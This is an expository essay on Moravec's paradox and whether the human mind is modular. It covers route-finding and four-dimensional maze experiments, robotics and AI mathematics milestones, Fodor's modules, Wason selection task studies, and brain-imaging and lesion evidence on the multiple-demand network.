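Researchers once expected that a machine, like a person, would need general abilities to play chess. Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that the game involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without most of these abilities. According to Chollet, the program and what its builders had learned were useful only for similar board games.

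He gives a later example from the video game Dota 2. OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play, beat top human players in 2019. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. The program had more skill than they did but adapted less well.

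### Shortest and longest routes

In chess, people compete with machines that have far more speed and memory. Chollet's evidence is more precise because it compares how people do on two tasks that look almost the same, one they do well and one they do badly. A shortage of memory can't easily explain that difference.

One of his examples is the traveling salesman problem, which means finding the shortest round trip through a set of points. With 10 or 20 points on a map, people's routes come close to the best known ones and are, on average, shorter than 99.9% of random routes. People work quickly, and the time they take grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. They seem to rely mainly on seeing the overall shape of a good route.

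Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006), in *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"*, tested whether people's talent for finding short routes is a specific, inborn ability or part of a general spatial intelligence. They reasoned that a general spatial intelligence should make people equally good at finding the longest route. In two experiments, people were significantly better at finding short routes than long ones. Their long routes were also significantly worse than those of the furthest-neighbor rule, which always goes next to the most distant unvisited point.

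Suppose four towns lie along a straight road, at kilometers 0, 1, 9 and 10. The shortest round trip is 20 kilometers. A traveler who starts from the first town and follows this very simple rule goes to kilometer 10, back to 1, out to 9 and home again. That trip is 10 + 9 + 8 + 9 = 36 kilometers, the maximum for a round trip that visits each town once.

Computers can sometimes find the longest route through a set of points faster than the shortest. Fekete (2016) showed in *Finding Longest Geometric Tours* that a computer can find the longest route through points on a flat surface in time proportional to the number of points, if it measures distances along a street grid. No known method finds the shortest route that fast.

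Chronicle and colleagues consider their result consistent with a specific, inborn ability. It is evidence against the idea that people use the same all-purpose spatial skill to find short and long routes. But it doesn't show that the ability is inborn, because adults have practised finding short routes all their lives and have almost never needed a long one. The experiment also tested what people do without instruction. Anyone can learn the furthest-neighbor rule in a minute and would then do as well as the rule.

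People can also improve at the ordinary problem. Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, gave 28 people 28 sets of points, told them how long their routes were and let them try again as often as they liked. The routes got shorter with repeated attempts.

*Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes* (Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that made it harder to rely on vision. It used 30 problems with 50 cities each. The cities came in two colors, and the distance between cities of different colors counted double, so the route that looked shortest was no longer the best one.

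Results varied much more than on ordinary problems, with routes 3% to 32% worse than the best possible. Several people grouped the cities by color and switched colors only twice, the minimum. Others switched more often when the distances made it worthwhile, and one person averaged 22 switches.

The researchers compared these routes with those of a computer model of human vision. One version of the model grouped cities by location and then accounted for the switching costs, and it did worse than most of the people. A second version first rearranged the cities in three dimensions so that distance reflected the full cost of each trip, and it could reproduce what people did. The participants' visual habits no longer fitted the problem, yet some of them coped well while others did badly. If they had had only a fixed ability to see short routes, they would all have done badly.

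### Mazes in four dimensions

Chollet's other main example is that people can hardly navigate or solve shape-packing puzzles in four dimensions. He suggests they rely on perceptual strategies, supported by brain cells that evolved for navigating flat surfaces.

Locating a point in ordinary space takes three numbers, such as its distances east, north and up. Four-dimensional space requires one more, for a direction at right angles to the other three. Nobody has ever seen such a direction, but a computer can simulate a space that has one.

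*Four-dimensional spatial reasoning in humans* (2008) describes an experiment in which people practised finding their way through a virtual four-dimensional maze. They followed a winding corridor to its end and then had to point back to the start, which they could no longer see. This is a standard test of spatial ability, because a person can pass it only by keeping track of every turn.

*Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*, a review of such experiments, reports that five adults practiced at home for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. The maze appeared on a flat screen, with colors from red to blue showing the position in the fourth dimension. After each attempt, the participants learned how far off their pointing was. In the laboratory, they improved quickly over about 20 attempts, leveled off, and then improved again after about 160.

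The participants might have managed this with ordinary three-dimensional reasoning and a few tricks, so the researchers simulated two solvers that used only three-dimensional reasoning. The participants did better than both. The researchers suggest that the brain may have general rules for spatial information rather than a built-in map of three-dimensional space, and that people can apply these rules to other kinds of space with practice.

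Similarly, Ambinder, Wang, Crowell and colleagues (2009) report in *Human four-dimensional spatial intuition in virtual reality* that people with a basic knowledge of geometry can learn to judge lengths and angles in four dimensions.

These findings weaken Chollet's example considerably. He is right that people start with a strong bias toward the space they live in, since it took weeks of practice to do something in four dimensions that comes easily in three. But this bias changes with experience, so it is more like the expectations of a Laplace predictor that has already seen many flips than a fixed guess. The evidence is limited because the maze experiment had only five participants and neither experiment tested the packing puzzles that Chollet also mentions.

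### The choice of examples

Moravec's paradox may be partly a result of which tasks people choose to talk about. The AI as Normal Technology essay argues that nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and see whether the two are related. The essay sorts tasks into four groups instead:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
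|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs, predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Soccer and web search fit Moravec's paradox, but tic-tac-toe and predicting stock prices don't. AI researchers pay most attention to the tasks that fit. Programmers solve tasks like tic-tac-toe every day without anyone writing about it, and hardly anyone makes progress on tasks like predicting stock prices.

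Ignoring the tasks that don't fit Moravec's paradox can create the appearance of a pattern where none exists. Suppose there were 100 tasks in each of the four groups. Half of the tasks that are easy for people would be hard for AI, and so would half of those that are hard for people, so how hard a task is for people would be unrelated to how hard it is for AI. If everyone ignored the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the remaining 200 would fit the paradox perfectly.

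*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a forum post, gives a related explanation. It attributes the paradox to our habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, since surprising examples are easy to remember. One commenter defends the paradox, writing that deep learning has given machines far better perception than they had a decade earlier, but that computer vision still has a gap to close.

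The criticism is strong against anyone who uses the paradox to predict what AI will do next. Computer vision, for instance, was a standard example of a task that was easy for people and hard for machines, until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. The criticism is less damaging to Goldfeder and colleagues, who need only a few clear cases, not a rule that covers every task, to show that how hard a task feels to people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

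The essay also doubts the evolutionary explanation. When Moravec wrote that reasoning was not so difficult, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which could work out how to stack blocks. These programs worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which comes easily to people but has been hard to build into machines. If reasoning depends on older abilities, as Moravec himself believed, there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to learn first.

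### Stairs, roads and theorems

Robots still give the paradox some support. In December 2025, the investor Stephanie Zhan told a conference that "what looks hard is easy, but what looks easy is really hard", according to Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025). Many robots that could do backflips still had trouble climbing stairs or picking up a glass of water. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, said robots were good at complex tasks in controlled environments.

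Specialists were still cautious a few months later. For *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff*, published in Quanta Magazine in March 2026, a reporter asked two roboticists whether the best-known humanoid robots could handle any stairs or any doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, answered "not reliably". Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas, did not think the problem was totally solved.

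However, Moravec's explanation doesn't fit the backflip very well. Backflips and stairs both take balance and control of the body, so the age of the skills doesn't explain the difference. Pathak's comment suggests a better explanation. A robot can do a backflip on a flat floor in nearly the same way every time, while stairs, doors and glasses vary from one building to the next. "AI as Normal Technology" makes a similar distinction between closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, and open ones such as law.

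Driving is an open domain that depends on seeing and moving, and machines have become good at it. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million miles driven by its cars without a driver, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The article also reports that California barred the cars from freeways in November after several of them drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt.

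Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect mistakes like these, since almost any adult driver understands what a line of police cars means. But the safety record shows that machines can learn a skill based on perception and movement, though it took them much longer than it takes people. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, while a teenager can usually learn to drive in less than a year.

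Mathematics provides the clearest support for Moravec's view of abstract thought. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The result implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method can do it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

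Only months after roboticists said that stairs were not a solved problem, an AI proved a conjecture that specialists had failed to prove. Moravec's explanation predicts this order. But the proof came 38 years after his book was published, so for most of that time research mathematics was hard for both people and AI.

This order could also have explanations other than evolution. The AI as Normal Technology essay suggests that AI improves fastest where it can get immediate and accurate feedback on millions of attempts, as it can in chess but not in law. Mathematics has this advantage too, because a computer can check a formal proof, and OpenAI's proof of the conjecture came with a version for the proof checker Lean. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of written mathematics, while there is no comparable record of how it feels to climb stairs. The essay also calls superhuman AI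 reasoning a myth, but the new proofs make that much harder to believe, at least for mathematics.

### What the paradox leaves open about the mind

Moravec's paradox is about the relative difficulty of tasks. It supports the view that human effort is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine, and that people are much better at some things than at others. It does not establish that the mind is made of special-purpose parts, because at least three quite different kinds of mind could produce the same pattern.

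The mind may be made entirely of evolved mechanisms, each for its own kind of problem. The mechanisms for seeing and moving would be older and better than those for reasoning. Evolutionary psychologists who believe in massive modularity hold a view of this kind.

A mind with a single learning mechanism could also find some tasks easier than others because it has had far more practice at them. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 26,000 hours of practice at seeing by the age of six, and perhaps none at chess. Such a child would find seeing easy and chess hard even if evolution had prepared the brain equally for both. Practice can't explain all of the difference, since many animals can walk within hours of birth, but it could explain part of it in people.

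A mind could also combine old, specialized systems for seeing and moving with a slower system that works on many kinds of problem. This seems closest to what Moravec meant, and it fits the route experiments well. People find short routes almost at a glance, but they can still work out a strategy when the problem changes. If human minds work this way, chess would be hard for people because they have to play it with their general abilities, and their difficulty would be a sign of those abilities.

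All three minds would lose to a chess computer and find walking easier than calculus. To tell them apart, researchers have to test how people reason when the subject of a problem changes but its logic stays the same.

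## Reasoning experiments and the theory of mental modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of special-purpose mental mechanisms, which he called modules, in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Each module handles one kind of input largely on its own. Fodor thought that people use modules to see and to understand speech, but reason in some other way. Others have since argued that reasoning consists of modules too, and their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle about four cards.

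### Fodor's modules

Fodor listed nine features of modules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains in detail. A system needs only most of them to count as a module, and it can have them to different degrees. The table lists six of the nine.

| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | It answers a narrow range of questions | A system that only recognizes faces |
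| Automatic | It runs whether or not the person wants it to | English speakers can't hear spoken English as mere noise |
| Fast | It takes half a second or less | People can repeat speech about a quarter of a second behind the speaker |
| Sealed off | It uses only its input and its own store of information | An illusion persists after the viewer learns the truth |
| Closed to inspection | The person is aware of the result but not the steps | Listeners know what a sentence means but not how they worked it out |
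| Separately breakable | Damage can disable it and leave the rest intact | Some people can't recognize faces but are otherwise normal |

The other three are simple outputs, a fixed location in the brain and a regular timetable of development in childhood.

Fodor considered a module's isolation from the rest of a person's knowledge its most important feature. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length have arrowheads that point inward on one line and outward on the other. One line looks longer even after the viewer has measured both with a ruler, because the visual system can't use the knowledge that they are equal.

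Perception and language fit the description fairly well, though not perfectly. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word that ends in "eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange, so the meaning of the sentence seems to affect what they hear. The Müller-Lyer illusion also hardly works on some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert, which suggests that childhood experience shapes it. Fodor's defenders can accept this, since a module could develop differently in different surroundings and still be sealed off in adults.

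Fodor argued that reasoning can't work this way, because anything a person knows might be relevant to what they should believe. He said botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if only we could find the connection. Tree rings, for example, hold traces of ancient solar storms. People also judge a new idea by how simple and plausible it is given everything else they believe. A system sealed off from most of a person's knowledge couldn't make these connections or judgments. Fodor concluded that the "central" systems, which form beliefs and make plans, are not modules.

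Fodor therefore believed that the mind has both special-purpose parts and general-purpose reasoning. On his view, evidence that vision is specialized does not count against general intelligence. To rule it out, critics would have to show that reasoning is specialized too.

### The argument for massive modularity

Massive modularity is the view that the whole mind, including reasoning, consists of evolved modules. Its best-known defenders are the psychologist Leda Cosmides, the anthropologist John Tooby, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and the philosopher Peter Carruthers.

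Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, argues that evolution could not have produced a mind with only a few general-purpose mechanisms, and that flexibility is "evolutionary death" unless specialized mechanisms guide it. A mind without them would have no guide to success, because what counts as success differs between problems such as choosing food and choosing a mate. Often only a narrow range of behavior works and mistakes are harmful, so an animal that relied on trial and error would lose out to one that already knew roughly what to do. Trial and error would also teach some lessons too late. For example, an animal that mates with a close relative gets no warning at the time that its offspring may be unhealthy.

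This is a strong argument against a mind with no innate guidance, but a mind could have innate guidance without being a set of modules. Hunger and pain could give a general learner goals, and inductive biases could make some things easier to learn than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another possibility, proposed by the philosopher Richard Samuels, in which a few general problem-solving devices draw on a library of specialized programs. It isn't clear that these would do worse than a large collection of specialized devices.

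Carruthers also argues that a system that had to consult everything a person knows would never finish computing, so every mental system must lack access to some of that knowledge. Samuels answers that a system can have access to everything without using all of it. A person with a library card can borrow any book but doesn't have to read them all.

Carruthers also defines modules much more loosely. He drops most of Fodor's nine features, including the requirement that a module be sealed off from information held elsewhere in the mind. His modules are separate working parts that can break down independently and whose internal steps are hidden from the rest of the mind. A mind made of such modules could be far more flexible than one made of Fodor's.

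Because general arguments can't settle how people reason, Cosmides turned to the Wason selection task, an experiment the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966.

### Letters, numbers and cassava root

In the abstract version, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, G, 7 and 8. Participants must choose the cards they need to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 7 on the other."

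The right answer is A and 8. Only a card with an A and a number other than 7 would make the rule false. The A might have the wrong number on its back, and the 8 might have an A. The 7 doesn't matter, because the rule allows other letters to go with a 7. Most people choose A and 7, or just A. Only about 10% get it right, according to *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995).

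Cosmides gave people a similar problem about a fictional tribe whose men want to eat cassava root, an aphrodisiac. The tribe has a rule that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a facial tattoo. Each card represents one man, with what he is eating on one side and whether he has a tattoo on the other. Participants must look for men who may be breaking the rule.

| Abstract version | Cheating version | Turn it over? |
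|---|---|---|
| A | Eating cassava root | Yes |
| G | Eating molo nuts | No |
| 7 | Has a tattoo | No |
| 8 | Has no tattoo | Yes |

Cosmides calls a rule of this kind a social contract, because it requires people to give something up or meet a condition before they take a benefit. A cheater takes the benefit without doing either. She reasoned that cooperation could hardly have evolved if people had been unable to notice when others took advantage of them, so she predicted that people would be good at finding cheaters even in unfamiliar situations.

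To test this, she also told a story in which the rule was only a description. Men with tattoos lived in a different place from men without them, and perhaps each group ate whatever grew nearby. Each of the two experiments had 24 Harvard students, and every student solved four problems. The first experiment used a social law and the second used a private exchange between two people.

| Problem | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment |
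|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar social contract | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar description | 21% | 25% |
| Abstract rule | 25% | 29% |
| Familiar description, about transport | 46% | 38% |

Students did much better on the problem about men who needed a tattoo to eat cassava root than on the one about transport, even though none of them had ever met such a man. This is evidence against the assumption, made by many psychologists, that people did better on some rules because they could remember cases that broke them.

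The students might have become more logical when they thought about social contracts. Cosmides tested this by reversing the rule: "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Taken literally, only a tattooed man who doesn't eat cassava root breaks this rule, so the logical answer is to check the man with the tattoo and the man eating molo nuts. But the possible cheaters are still the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo.

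In a new group of 24 students, 67% chose the two possible cheaters, and only one student gave the logical answer. When the rule described a private exchange, 75% chose the possible cheaters and nobody gave the logical answer. People weren't applying formal logic to the words of the rule. Cosmides concluded that people have specialized mental procedures for social contracts, including one that looks for cheaters.

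Ordinary understanding of language could explain this result too. A child who hears "if you finish your homework, you can watch television" knows there will be no television without homework, although the sentence doesn't strictly imply this. The students may have enforced the law as they understood it from the story rather than the exact wording of the rule.

### Replications and the difference between laws and facts

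Other researchers have found the same advantage for social contracts. *Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task* (1993) reports four experiments with 760 people, and the first replicated the advantage. It appeared both when each person solved several problems and when each solved only one.

Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined the results of 228 experiments.

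| Kind of rule | Number of experiments | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 104 | 19% |
| Everyday facts | 44 | 29% |
| Obligation or permission | 80 | 64% |

These percentages include only people who gave one of the four standard answers, so they overstate the success rates among all participants. The gap between the kinds of rule is still very large.

However, rules of obligation pose a different logical problem. In the abstract version, people must find out whether a rule is true. In the cassava version, they only have to find out who might be breaking a law, and a man who eats cassava root without a tattoo doesn't make that law false. Sperber and colleagues agree with earlier critics on this point. It also applies to Cosmides's main comparison, because the same words were a law in one of her stories and a statement of fact in the other.

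A fairer test would compare social contracts with other rules about what people may do. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak used a rule with almost no content, which required anyone who took action A to satisfy precondition P first. With this rule, 61% of people solved the problem, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. This suggests that people are good at reasoning about permissions in general, whether or not anyone gains from breaking the rule. Cosmides objects that the permission problem included a helpful paraphrase and some context, and the other problem did not. She also ran her own experiments on permissions that were not social contracts, and reports that the results supported her theory over Cheng and Holyoak's.

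### Relevance

Sperber and colleagues have a more general explanation. They think most people interpret the rule as they would any other remark and choose the cards that seem relevant to its meaning, without reasoning about the cards at all. A rule about As and 7s makes people think of cards with an A and a 7, whereas a law against underage drinking makes them think of underage drinkers, which happens to lead them to the right cards.

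A variation from the early 1970s supports this. About 60% of people succeed with an abstract rule such as "If there is an A on one side, there is not a 7 on the other side." The right cards are now A and 7, the two that the rule mentions. People can choose these cards without understanding why they are right, and the problem has nothing to do with cheating.

If the explanation is correct, people should do well whatever the rule is about, as long as the case that breaks it is easy to imagine and worth knowing about. *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (Sperber and Girotto, 2002) describes a test of this. Participants imagined that they were journalists in a small principality whose prince denied that it had serious economic problems. He claimed that "if a person is of working age, then this person has a job." The four cards showed a person aged 32, a person aged 79, a person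 with a job and a person without one.

The correct choice is the 32-year-old and the person without a job, and 70% of people made it. An unemployed person would prove the prince wrong, and unemployment is a familiar idea that matters in a story about the economy. Other participants tested the prince's claim that anyone older than 65 is without a job. A working 70-year-old would disprove this claim, but that is a less familiar category and would hardly embarrass the prince. Only 25% solved this version.

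The prince's claim was a statement of fact and involved no obligation or cheater. The 70% success rate is about as high as the rate Cosmides found for social contracts, so neither her theory nor the difference between laws and facts can fully explain why people do well on some versions.

The same approach can make people fail with a rule of obligation. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, used the rule that travelers to East Africa must have a cholera immunization. When the rule was in force, 62% chose the travelers who might have broken it. In another version, the rule had lapsed and people had to check whether misinformed travelers had obeyed it anyway, so the useful thing to find out was who had followed the rule. Only 15% gave the standard correct answer, while 71% chose the two cards that fitted the rule.

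Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that when two mental systems could both handle a problem, the more specialized one takes over, a principle they call pre-emptive specificity. Understanding of language could then explain the prince's problem, while a specialized system for social contracts dealt with the cassava root problem. They also proposed a separate system for managing hazards, which could cover rules about precautions such as immunization.

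This is possible, but the card experiments give little reason to believe it, since relevance can explain both sets of results. Sperber and Girotto go further and conclude that nobody has yet properly tested the theory of cheater detection. They argue that the selection task is the wrong tool because people act on their first understanding of the problem, which they form before any specialized reasoning can begin.

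The evidence now favors relevance over a cheater-detection module as an explanation of the card experiments. It doesn't rule out such a module or show that the mind has a general faculty of reasoning. Sperber and Girotto regard the ability to understand what others mean as itself an evolved module.

### Are people bad at abstract reasoning?

The usual mistake on the abstract version is less serious than the low scores suggest, so the scores don't necessarily show that people can reason only about familiar human concerns. Suppose the A card and the 8 card each have a 50% chance of breaking the rule. A person who turns over only the A will misjudge the rule only if the A card fits it and the 8 card breaks it. As Sperber and colleagues point out, this person would judge the rule correctly in three cases out of four and still fail the task.

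People also improve quickly with feedback. In 1970, Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason published a version in which people made a series of choices and saw the result of each immediately. Nearly everyone began by looking for cases that fitted the rule. They soon realized that cases that might break it were important, and by the end everyone had selected all of those cases.

Ragni and colleagues found at least 15 theories of the selection task and call this "embarrassing for cognitive science". They favor one by Johnson-Laird and Wason, in which people start with the cards the rule mentions and some then consider what would make the rule false. *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) quotes critics who reply that this model often fails to fit the data and that psychologists are still far from narrowing down the theories. The experiments establish that the subject of a problem strongly affects how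 people reason at first, but they provide much weaker evidence about what people can learn.

### How modules could work together

In 2000, Fodor raised an objection to massive modularity known as the input problem. Suppose the mind consists entirely of specialized modules, and a person sees one neighbor hand another a basket of fruit. This might be a trade, a gift or the return of something borrowed, so some mechanism has to select the module that deals with it. That mechanism would have to handle every kind of situation, so it would be general-purpose, and the mind would not consist entirely of specialized modules.

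The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett answered that no such mechanism is necessary. An enzyme in a cell floats among thousands of kinds of molecules but acts only on those that fit its shape. Similarly, the systems for perception and language could put their results in a shared workspace, where each module could pick up whatever matched its own kind of input and return its results for other modules to use.

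Barrett's answer shows that a mind made of modules doesn't need a central dispatcher. It is less clear how a module would recognize abstract input. Sperber and Girotto mention vampire bats, which share blood. A bat can apparently detect a cheater because the cheater has a swollen stomach but doesn't share. Human agreements vary endlessly, and cheating on them has no such simple sign, so people have to understand an agreement before they can tell whether someone has broken it. They would therefore have done much of the difficult work before the cheater-detection module started.

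Cosmides accepts that the human system must be flexible. She expects it to work for any item that people regard as a cost or a benefit, because humans have always exchanged a wide and changing range of things. Such a module would be specialized in one kind of relationship but could handle cassava root, rent or software licenses.

Another difficulty is that ordinary thoughts combine several subjects. Someone deciding whether to lend a ladder to a clumsy neighbor has to think about physics, danger and friendship together. Carruthers suggests that language combines them, since a sentence can join ideas from any of the modules. If he and Barrett are right, a massively modular mind could still solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems. Their defense therefore weakens the argument that special-purpose parts would rule out general intelligence.

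### A disagreement about levels

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the two sides have misunderstood each other for decades. They distinguish three levels for describing a mind. The intentional level describes a person who has beliefs, makes decisions and pays attention. The functional level describes mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the implementational level describes nerve cells and chemistry. They compare these levels to the taste of vanilla ice cream, the structure of the vanillin molecule and the physics of its particles. All three descriptions can be correct, but looking for the taste in a drawing of the molecule would be a mistake.

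Pietraszewski and Wertz place Fodor at the intentional level because a sealed-off module must be sealed off from something, which they take to be the "you" that seems to be in charge. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where there are only mechanisms and no "you". They call any mechanism with a function a module. Pietraszewski and Wertz say massive modularity in this sense is "boringly axiomatic", since natural selection is the only known source of complex functions.

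Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, agrees that people have used the word inconsistently but denies that the whole dispute is confused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of this reply, most supporters of massive modularity believe that modules are domain-specific as well as functional, and some opponents object mainly to domain specificity rather than to the idea that modules are sealed off. Whether the mind consists of domain-specific mechanisms is a real question that experiments can help answer.

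Egeland's reply is convincing. A mechanism that learns about any subject would have a function, so it would count as a module in the broad sense that Pietraszewski and Wertz describe. Massive modularity would then be true, but we couldn't infer from it how widely people can learn. Only the stronger version would limit human intelligence, and the evidence for it is weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, studies of brain damage offer little support because people who lose the ability to reason about social exchange also have other social difficulties.

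### Core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke takes a position between a blank slate and massive modularity. She argues that infants start with a few systems of core knowledge, which include basic assumptions about objects, agents, number and space. For instance, infants expect a solid object to move along a continuous path and not to pass through other objects, and they tend to look longer at a scene in which one object seems to pass through another. These systems are specialized, but children can build on and combine them to learn things that none of the systems contains.

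Linda Hermer and Spelke studied one such combination in the 1990s. They hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall, then turned toddlers around until they lost their sense of direction. The toddlers searched the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one about equally often. Those two corners look the same if you go only by the room's shape, and the toddlers, unlike adults, didn't use the blue wall to tell them apart. Hermer and Spelke suggested that language lets people combine shape and color in a thought such as "left of the blue wall". Toddlers in later studies did use a colored wall when the room was larger, so language can't be the whole explanation.

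Chollet's 2019 paper took the assumptions it treats as innate in humans from this theory. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. He designed the puzzles to require only basic ideas about objects, goals, counting and geometry, so that knowledge from school would give people little advantage.

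Core knowledge also helps with everyday learning. A child who already divides the world into objects can learn what a cup is without first working out which patches of color belong together. Assuming that objects are stable would be a handicap in a world where they weren't, but it is useful in subjects as different as cooking, chemistry and chess.

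## Brain evidence on specialized regions, shared networks and rewired senses

Reasoning experiments record people's answers, which leaves much to dispute about the mechanisms behind them. Brain studies look for those mechanisms more directly. Researchers have found regions used mainly for one kind of problem, such as recognizing faces, and regions used for almost any difficult problem. They have also studied brains with unusual or missing sensory input to find out what else a region can do.

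### Regions for faces and language

The best-known specialized region is a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher and two colleagues named it the fusiform face area in 1997 after studying it with functional MRI, a scan that tracks brain activity through changes in the blood.

A scan can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the brain needs that region to do it. In *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, Allison, Ginter and colleagues describe stronger evidence from 24 patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain. At small sites in the same part of the brain, faces produced an electrical response that scrambled faces, cars and butterflies did not. When the researchers stimulated these sites with a current, patients often temporarily could not name familiar faces.

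Language has regions of its own too. In 1861, Paul Broca announced that the left frontal lobe was the seat of speech, and researchers have argued ever since about whether Broca's area, part of that lobe, handles only language or also other tasks, such as holding information in mind. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, found that the area contains some regions that respond quite specifically to language, and others around them that respond to many kinds of task. The positions of these regions differ from person to person, and averaging many brains blurs them together, so the researchers analyzed each person's scans separately.

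These findings rule out a brain made of uniform, all-purpose tissue, but few defenders of general intelligence think the brain is like that. Fodor himself expected perception and language to be specialized. People seem to use the regions around the language areas for reasoning, so those regions matter more to the dispute.

### The multiple-demand network

Those regions belong to what the neuroscientist John Duncan calls the multiple-demand system, a network in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain. It becomes active during hard tasks of many kinds. According to *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension*, other researchers call roughly the same regions the "cognitive control network" or the "task-positive network".

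In 2013, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher compared hard and easy versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. The same frontal and parietal regions were more active during the hard versions.

*Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual respond differentially* reports a similar result from nine people, who watched a series of items and had to notice when one matched the item a set number of steps earlier. A harder version required them to remember more. One region at the front of the brain was more active in the harder version whether the items were letters, faces, scenes or words. Two neighboring regions, one of them a language region, showed no significant increase for any of the four types of item.

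Duncan thinks the network assembles a "mental program" for whatever a person is trying to do, one step at a time. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* lists several findings that fit this account. The network becomes more active as people receive more instructions for a new task. In the matching regions of a monkey's brain, single nerve cells change what they respond to, depending on what the animal needs to know at that moment. People with major damage to the frontal lobes may understand a rule but still break it.

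A defender of massive modularity could reply that a region may look general only because it contains many small, specialized groups of cells. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* treats this as a real possibility. Generality could belong to single cells, to a region as a whole, or only to the cortex as a whole. These possibilities are hard to distinguish with a scanner because it measures many thousands of cells at once.

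Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, found that the network represents rules about sounds differently from rules about pictures, which suggests that it keeps some kinds of information apart. But this doesn't make it a set of modules in the sense that matters here, because it could keep sounds and pictures apart and still hold any rule that a person makes up. The flexible cells in monkeys also count against the idea that each cell has one fixed job.

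### Brain damage and reasoning

The network might become active just because people are making an effort, without contributing much to the result. If so, damage to it shouldn't affect reasoning. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tested this in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, which studied 80 patients with lasting damage to a limited part of the brain.

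The researchers first mapped where two networks usually lie in healthy people. They scanned 63 volunteers doing a memory task to locate the multiple-demand network, and 220 volunteers reading sentences and nonsense words to locate the language network. They then calculated how much of each patient's damage fell within each network.

The researchers measured fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, with timed puzzles made of shapes and letters. The patients hadn't done these puzzles before their injuries, so the researchers estimated their earlier scores from their age and how well they could pronounce unusual words, an ability that usually survives brain damage. They counted the difference between the estimated and actual scores as the patient's loss.

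The patients also had to think of as many words as possible beginning with a certain letter. The researchers removed the part of this score that reasoning ability could predict. The table shows how strongly damage to each network correlated with the results. A negative number means that patients with more damage did worse.

| Damaged network | Change in reasoning | Finding words |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand | −0.30 | 0.17 |
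| Language | 0.04 | −0.28 |

Only the two negative correlations were statistically significant. Damage to the multiple-demand network affected reasoning, and damage to the language network affected finding words.

A correlation of −0.30 is fairly weak, meaning that damage to the network accounts for about 9% of the differences in how much reasoning ability the patients lost. But the maps came from other people's brains, and the network's position varies from person to person, so the researchers could only estimate how much of it each patient had lost. This probably makes the correlation look weaker than it is.

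In 2010, Woolgar, Duncan and others reported that damage to certain frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of reasoning ability, while damage elsewhere did not. They studied the same 80 patients, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently.

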